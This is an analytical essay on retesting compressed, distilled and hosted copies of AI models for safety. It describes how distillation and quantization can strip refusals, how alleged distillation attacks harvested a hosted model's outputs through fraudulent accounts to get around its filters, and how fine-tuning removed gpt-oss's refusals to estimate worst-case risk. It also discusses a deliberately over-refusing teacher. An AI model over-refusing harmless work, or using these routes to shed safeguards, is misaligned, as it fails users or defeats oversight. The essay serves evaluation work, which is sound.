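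Training a student model on examples chosen for safety can still make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained to resist jailbreaks using responses from OpenAI's o1-mini became less safe, although o1-mini itself gave in to only 3.1 percent of jailbreak attempts. The researchers suggest that distillation amplified small flaws in the teacher and that the students forgot some of their earlier safety training. If the students did forget, the same thing could happen with a flawless teacher.

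Other attempts to transfer safety through distillation have gone better. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers made a teacher model so prone to refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests. In all four tests, the students reportedly picked up its safety features without the excessive refusals. Distillation can therefore strengthen safeguards when developers design the training to do so, but for that reason the result is a poor guide to students that learn only from useful answers.

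Von Rad and colleagues got mixed results from the distilled models they tested. Low-Rank Clone had the lowest safety score in the paper's table but scored 24 percent higher than the original Qwen model on fairness. The two Minitron students had similar safety scores, but one kept 71 percent of Llama's truthfulness score and the other kept 54 percent. A developer who checked only one of these measures would be misled about the others.

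### Distillation through a hosted service

A hosted model can refuse a request, filters can block its answer, and the company can close a suspicious user's account. A student model that someone else trains on saved answers has none of these protections. The filters still keep blocked answers out of the student's training data, but the student can learn general skills from harmless exchanges and later use them for a harmful purpose. For example, finding bugs in one's own code takes many of the same skills as finding flaws to exploit in someone else's.

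Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, and used those exchanges to improve their own models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes the allegation to Anthropic and doesn't independently confirm it.

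The number of exchanges doesn't show how much capability the companies gained, but distillation can work with far fewer examples, as it did with the 7,500 problems that Li and colleagues used. If the allegation is right, a developer's safeguards can work as intended on its own service while models distilled from its model run elsewhere without them. The developer can't evaluate the capabilities of those distilled models unless their makers release them or provide access.

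### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Removing harmful material from a teacher's output may not remove every trace of the teacher's behaviour. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Students pruned from their teacher, such as Minitron, meet this condition, but the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 don't, so subliminal learning is less likely to explain what they learned from R1.

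*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to refusals. The researchers shift a teacher's activations along the refusal direction to weaken its refusals by a chosen amount, then study how much of the weakness reaches the student. They note that evaluations of distilled models usually check whether task skills carried over and ignore traits like this. When a student shares its teacher's starting model, checking the training text for harmful content is therefore not enough to rule out a safety problem.

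### Models of the reliability–safety trade-off

Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to describe how refusals change under distillation. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, reduce a model's behaviour to two probabilities. Reliability, R, is the chance that it answers an ordinary request, and safety, S, is the chance that it refuses a hazardous one. In their model the two obey:

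logit(R) + logit(S) = K, where logit(u) = ln( u / (1 − u) )

K measures how well the model tells hazardous requests from ordinary ones. At a given K, a model that answers more ordinary requests also refuses fewer hazardous ones, so both rates can improve only if K rises. For example, at a K of 3.47, a model that answers 80 percent of ordinary requests refuses 89 percent of hazardous ones. If it answers 95 percent of ordinary requests, it refuses only 63 percent of hazardous ones.

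A teacher that answers ordinary requests and refuses hazardous ones raises the student's K. A teacher that answers everything makes the student more willing to answer both kinds of request. For example, a student's R could rise from 0.90 to 0.96 while its S falls from 0.90 to 0.77, with K unchanged. The model represents the teacher's influence on each kind of request separately, so it doesn't explain how training on harmless tasks alone can weaken a student's refusals.

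Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*. The sum of the two logits can't exceed a value set by how well the model's internal states separate ordinary from hazardous requests. If some internal state occurs with only one kind of request, that value is infinite, so the sum is unconstrained.

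They also predict what happens when each student becomes the teacher of a smaller one. In their model, each student starts with a fraction α less of its teacher's ability to discriminate, and γ is the strength with which training pulls it towards the teacher. Repeated distillation erases the ability completely if α exceeds:

tanh γ / (1 + tanh γ)

With γ at 0.9, the limit is 0.42. If each student in a chain initially loses half of its teacher's ability to tell hazardous requests from ordinary ones, the students would eventually refuse both equally often, while a chain that loses a fifth each time could retain some of that ability.

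Neither paper tests these predictions with a distillation experiment. Both papers compare the trade-off curve with published results from other researchers, who had varied how readily a given model refused. Du and colleagues used one set of results, in which K stayed close to 3.47, and Yi and colleagues added a second. Both sets roughly fit the curve, which supports the description of a single model but not the account of what passes from teacher to student.

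The formula can still help interpret tests of a compressed copy. If the copy refuses fewer harmful requests and answers more harmless ones, K shows whether it has become worse at telling the two apart or only more willing to answer. In the *Silent Alarm* results, Gemma-2-9B refused 95.8 percent of the harmful requests and 14.7 percent of the harmless ones at full precision, for a K of 4.9. At 4 bits it refused 96.2 and 15.0 percent, for a K of 5.0, so by this measure it distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well as before.

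## When and how a derived model should be tested again

Most compressed copies don't need every test their parent went through. A derived model needs some testing when a change could have raised its capability, weakened its safeguards or put it beyond the developer's control. It needs the full capability evaluations if those tests find a problem. No safety framework or law described so far sets out how to do this. Some steps in the procedure below come from published work, and the others are inferences from the evidence on cliffs, recovery and refusals.

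### Changes that call for new tests

OpenAI's footnote exempts a derived model from retesting unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability, but a developer that runs no tests may never find such a reason. A change to the model is a better trigger because the developer always knows when it has made one. The six triggers in the table are inferences.

| Change | Main concern | First tests |
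|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Refusals may weaken, and unlearned material may return | Comparison with the parent, refusal tests, questions on anything the parent unlearned |
| Pruning | Refusals may weaken, and a cheap repair may restore what the copy lost | The same, repeated after any repair |
| New student | It may surpass its teacher or never learn to refuse | Full capability evaluations if the teacher or the training text covers a dangerous subject |
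| Further training after compression | Lost capability may return | Comparison with both the parent and the untrained copy |
| New serving system | Settings, prompts or filters may differ | Comparison through the service itself, checks on filters and monitoring |
| Release of weights | Outsiders can retrain the model and run it without filters | Tests after adversarial fine-tuning |

The amount of testing should also depend on how close the parent model came to the threshold. If the parent stayed far below it under strong elicitation, a short comparison is enough for a quantized copy. If the parent came close to the threshold or crossed it, the copy should go through the whole procedure.

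A developer who prunes a model, retrains it and then rounds its weights should test it after each step. The driving network that Irfan and colleagues repaired, for example, lost some abilities again when rounded to 8 bits but none when rounded to 16. They also found that a network's driving could get worse while its commands stayed well within their tolerance for numerical agreement, so a developer should test the task itself even when the model's outputs are close to its parent's.

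### The procedure

*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) offers the closest published example of such a procedure. It tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. All the files were versions of models that can write code, and most were quantized. Seven each solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya proposes that libraries quickly test every file before publishing it and run longer tests only on files that do badly.

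That procedure is meant to find copies that perform too badly. A safety check can keep the same order of tests, but a high score becomes the reason for further testing, because the check has to find copies that perform too well.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Give the parent and the derived model the same questions | The EU Code calls for a comparison of scores; using the same questions is an inference from the data on answer flips |
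| 2. Test neighbouring compression settings | Inference from the uneven results of Patodiya and of Cheng and colleagues |
| 3. Try to restore capability before claiming a drop | Patodiya, for better quantization; further training is an inference |
| 4. Test safeguards separately | Kadadekar |
| 5. Run the full capability evaluations if any earlier step fails | Inference; Patodiya gives longer tests to files that fail a short one |
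| 6. Record the exact version tested | Patodiya, for the compression method; the other details are inferences |

In the first step, testers decide how large a rise they would accept, then test both models with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts. The derived model fails this step if the results can't rule out a larger rise.

Testing neighbouring settings shows whether a small change in settings sharply changes the copy's capability, since someone else may choose slightly different ones and get a much more capable copy. Patodiya's results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a coding model with 3 billion weights, show how unevenly capability can change between settings. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 164. The three 3-bit versions differ in which weights get extra bits.

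| Version | As published | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 0 | 106–113 |
| 3-bit, small | 0 | 13–30 |
| 3-bit, medium | 0 | 76–89 |
| 3-bit, large | 0 | 80–86 |
| 4-bit | 132 | – |

Calibration means using sample text to guide the rounding, as GPTQ and AWQ do. The published files solved far fewer tasks at 3 bits than at 4. After calibration, the 2-bit version solved more tasks than any of the 3-bit versions, and Patodiya hasn't found out why. A tester who checked only the 3-bit versions would have underestimated the 2-bit one. The sharp drop between 4 and 3 bits also didn't carry over to the 1.5-billion-weight model in the same family, which still worked at 2 and 3 bits without calibration.

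The same results show why a developer should attempt recovery before claiming that a copy has lost a capability. In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya concluded that the published files were defective. Patodiya later rebuilt five of the seven failing files from the original weights, and the rebuilt weights matched the published ones exactly. The problem was the method used to make the files, and better rounding restored much of the ability in four of the five.

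A developer who wants to relax safeguards should try harder than that to recover the lost capability, using every method described earlier that the copy's users could use. The claimed drop in capability fails this step if any attempt brings the copy near the threshold.

A general quality score is no help in checking safeguards, because refusals can disappear while quality holds steady. Kadadekar tested refusals directly and rejected four of five AWQ copies and five of six GPTQ copies, but none of the 16 GGUF copies at roughly 5 bits or more. Those tests used single English prompts. For a capability threshold, testers should add longer conversations and requests about the relevant danger, and check the filters and monitoring through the service that people will use.

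If the copy fails any of these steps, the developer runs the full capability evaluations on it. A loss of refusals is enough to count as a failure. The developer can skip the full evaluations by assuming that the copy is as capable as its parent and giving it safeguards to match. This often takes fewer resources when the parent has already crossed the threshold.

The last step is to record which file the testers used, because a model's name is not enough to identify it. Patodiya found the weights of a Phi-3.5 file from Ollama's library in three other places under unrelated names. Two of those copies were identical to the library's file, while the third matched only in its weights. Precision labels can also be misleading, as with some small Qwen files labelled as 2-bit or 3-bit that used between 5.4 and 5.9 bits per weight because their weight tables didn't fit the format.

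The record should therefore contain a digital fingerprint of the weights, the actual number of bits per weight, the compression method and any sample text it used. It should also include the prompt template, because two coding model files that lacked theirs solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks, but solved 98 and 101 with the right template.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose testers want to rule out a rise of more than 3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. They can do so if:

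(derived score − parent score) + 1.645 × standard error < 0.03

The factor 1.645 is the usual one for a one-sided test at 95 percent, which fits because only a rise matters here. If both models score 60 percent and each answers its own random sample of n questions, the standard error is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n). The number of questions for each model is then:

n = 0.48 × (1.645 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,440

If both models answer the same questions, those on which their results agree contribute no difference. When the results differ on 10 percent of questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses, the standard error is √(0.10 / n) and the requirement falls to:

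n = 0.10 × (1.645 / 0.03)² ≈ 300

These numbers assume that the observed scores are equal. An equally capable copy will score slightly higher than its parent by chance about half the time, and with only 300 questions it would then fail. To give such a copy an 80 percent chance of passing, testers need to replace 1.645 in the formula for n with 2.49.

| Comparison | Questions if observed scores are equal | Questions for an 80% chance of passing |
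|---|---|---|
| Same questions, 5% of results differ | 150 | 340 |
| Same questions, 10% differ | 300 | 690 |
| Same questions, 20% differ | 600 | 1,370 |
| Separate samples | 1,440 each | 3,300 each |

The EU Code does not define the "negligible margin of error" by which a model may outscore its reference. If the two models score equally on a 322-question test, such as the virology one, but one is right and the other wrong on 10 percent of the questions, the smallest rise that testers can rule out is 2.9 points. Ruling out a rise of 1 point would take about 2,700 questions. A developer who relies on this provision should therefore state the margin and the number of questions before testing. Otherwise, a test too small to detect a difference could be mistaken for evidence of equal risk.

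A developer who claims that a copy has fallen below a cut-off also needs a margin. The copy of Astra imagined earlier, which scored 30 percent on the virology test, would be too close to the 31 percent cut-off to count as below it. Testers could be 95 percent confident that a copy's true score is under 31 percent only if it answered at most 86 of the 322 questions correctly, or 26.7 percent.

Agent tests have far fewer tasks. OpenAI's newer set of browser flaws, for example, has 20. If a parent and its copy solved the same number of tasks but differed on two of them, the formula would give a margin of about 12 points, though the formula isn't reliable for so few tasks. Running each task repeatedly helps, but bringing the margin down to 3 points could take about 75 runs of each task on each model, and the result would still apply only to those 20 tasks. If a copy failed all 20, its true success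 rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 14 percent.

Developers can't realistically use this method to show that a copy is no better than its parent at long cyberattacks. They can instead run the whole agent test on the copy and compare the result with the threshold, or keep the parent's classification.

### Testing the version that people use

Even a thorough test can miss a change that happens after the model is deployed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse that August and September. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Another occasionally made unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

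The third fault involved numerical precision. Some operations ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. When Anthropic fixed this mismatch, the fix exposed a compiler bug that sometimes returned completely wrong candidates for the next token. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, and none of the three faults was deliberate compression. Its evaluations still missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

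Quality fell again in 2026 without any change to the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Internal evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first, but a broader set later linked the instruction to a 3 percent drop. Ruling out a drop of about that size takes hundreds of questions given to both versions.

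All these faults made the models worse, which isn't a safety problem in itself. But a capability evaluation run through a faulty service would underestimate the model, which would become more capable once engineers fixed the fault. A change in the serving system could also switch off a filter for a small share of requests, and a test of the model alone wouldn't detect that.

Differences are larger when other companies host a model. Moonshot AI reported in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts. Its later post, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes many of the odd scores to wrong token-sampling settings, but also describes a "stark contrast" between Moonshot's own service and another host on one benchmark. After testing more hosts, Moonshot called the difference widespread. The post gives scores only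 for Moonshot's own service. Moonshot also has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells access to Kimi itself.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives figures for one such gap. vLLM is open-source software for running language models. The test sent 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, many of which called for the model to use a tool. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the published weights running on vLLM produced 218. Most of the gap came from errors in how the software formatted the prompt. After fixes to the template, the count rose to about 1,000. An evaluator who had used the first setup would have badly underestimated Kimi as an agent, and someone who blamed quantization for the gap would have been wrong.

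Outsiders can check hosted models cheaply. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models from their one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound". Checking 96 hosted versions of 13 open models cost $7.20. Of these, 92 matched the advertised model, and one sold as Llama 4 Maverick was Gemma 4. In a finer comparison, 22 differed from other hosts' versions of the same model. Some of these differences may come from settings, such as whether reasoning is turned on. Of 15 hosts offering DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 ran it with reasoning on almost every request and three never used reasoning.

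Identifying a model doesn't establish its precision, because a 4-bit copy can still resemble its parent more than any other model. *Token Arena* (2026) therefore compares the token probabilities from a hosted model with those from the developer's own service on 1,024 fixed prompts:

fidelity = 100 × (1 − divergence / Z)

The divergence is a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that treats both models alike, and Z is a constant that sets the scale. A score below 95 is labeled "quantized or modified". *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a statistical test for the same purpose and tries it on a host that secretly replaces Gemma-2-9B with a 4-bit copy. Such tests can raise false alarms. According to Parikh, this one rejects an honest host 53 percent of the time when the host adds its own instructions to the prompt.

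These methods show that a served model has changed but not whether it has become more dangerous, so a failed check is a reason to start the procedure above on the served version.

### Released weights and the gpt-oss precedent

When anyone can download a model's weights, testing only the released version isn't enough. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for the models it released that August, states that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning.

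OpenAI trained private versions of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Overall, the fine-tuned versions scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in both areas. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High even after this training.

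The same approach can cover many derived models at once. If the most capable version OpenAI could make stayed below the threshold, an ordinary 3-bit or pruned copy is very unlikely to cross it. The conclusion is weaker for a copy that someone later trains on the outputs of a much stronger teacher, because OpenAI could test only with the methods and models it had in 2025.

OpenAI tested only the larger of the two models, reasonably assuming it was more capable. The larger model did score higher on most of the published benchmarks. On graduate-level science without tools, for example, it scored 80.1 percent and the smaller one 71.5 percent. On a mathematics competition with tools, however, the smaller model scored 98.7 percent and the larger one 97.9 percent. This gap is too small to mean much, but it suggests that developers should choose the worst-case model separately for each dangerous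 capability. OpenAI also tested a near-final version of the model instead of the one it released. The record should mention this difference, as Wallace and colleagues do.

### Objections to testing again

The obvious objection to retesting is cost, because experts in virology and computer security are scarce and a developer may make dozens of derived models from one parent. The procedure therefore uses experts only for copies that fail an inexpensive test. Patodiya's quick screen takes about 30 seconds per file, excluding the download. Moonshot's full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or 240 processor-hours. For comparison, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, though on different chips. Cost is a stronger objection to full agent tests and laboratory studies, so a developer may prefer to keep the parent's safeguards on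 the copy instead of running them.

Testing every community-made copy of an open model isn't feasible, since thousands may exist. The developer can avoid much of this work by testing the worst case once for the whole family. To do this, a skilled team strengthens the full-precision parent as an attacker would and tests it, and the developer applies the result to weaker copies. The result should have a review date and lapse sooner if a much better method of recovering lost capabilities or a stronger public model to distill from appears. Comparing files weight by weight would also keep testers from repeating tests on the same copy under different names.

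Other organisations could test copies that the developer didn't make. Model libraries could run quick tests when someone uploads a file, and hosting companies could check the versions they sell. Outside researchers already audit both, as Patodiya and Parikh did. Few of these groups could run dangerous-capability tests, which need restricted questions and secure facilities. Government AI institutes and specialist evaluators are better equipped to run them on the most popular copies. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who only quantizes a model normally takes on no duty to test it, so this testing would depend on voluntary effort or new rules.

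A more serious objection is that quick tests miss rare skills. Patodiya's screen covers only short Python tasks. A 2-bit copy of the 1.5-billion-weight coding model passed 13 of the screen's 15 tasks but solved only 10 of 49 other tasks, while a 4-bit copy solved 28 of those 49. Patodiya also ran longer tests on 56 randomly chosen files that had passed the screen, and all of them worked. But with a sample of that size, up to 22 of the 223 files it represents could still have been broken.

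Dangerous skills could go unnoticed in the same way. Testers can reduce the risk by choosing questions from the dangerous subject itself, especially ones the parent model only sometimes gets right, because small gains show up first on those questions. They can also measure the probability the model assigns to correct answers, which may rise before the score does.

Testing also delays release, which can itself do harm if the new version fixes a security flaw. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can run the automated comparison in hours, offer the new version to a small group first and return to the old one if a problem appears. Anthropic already released changes to small groups before the 2025 faults, and in 2026 it promised longer trial periods and more gradual releases for changes that might reduce Claude's intelligence. The developer can also keep the parent's safeguards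 in place while the slower tests run. None of this works for downloadable weights, which the developer can't recall, so the full tests have to come before their release.
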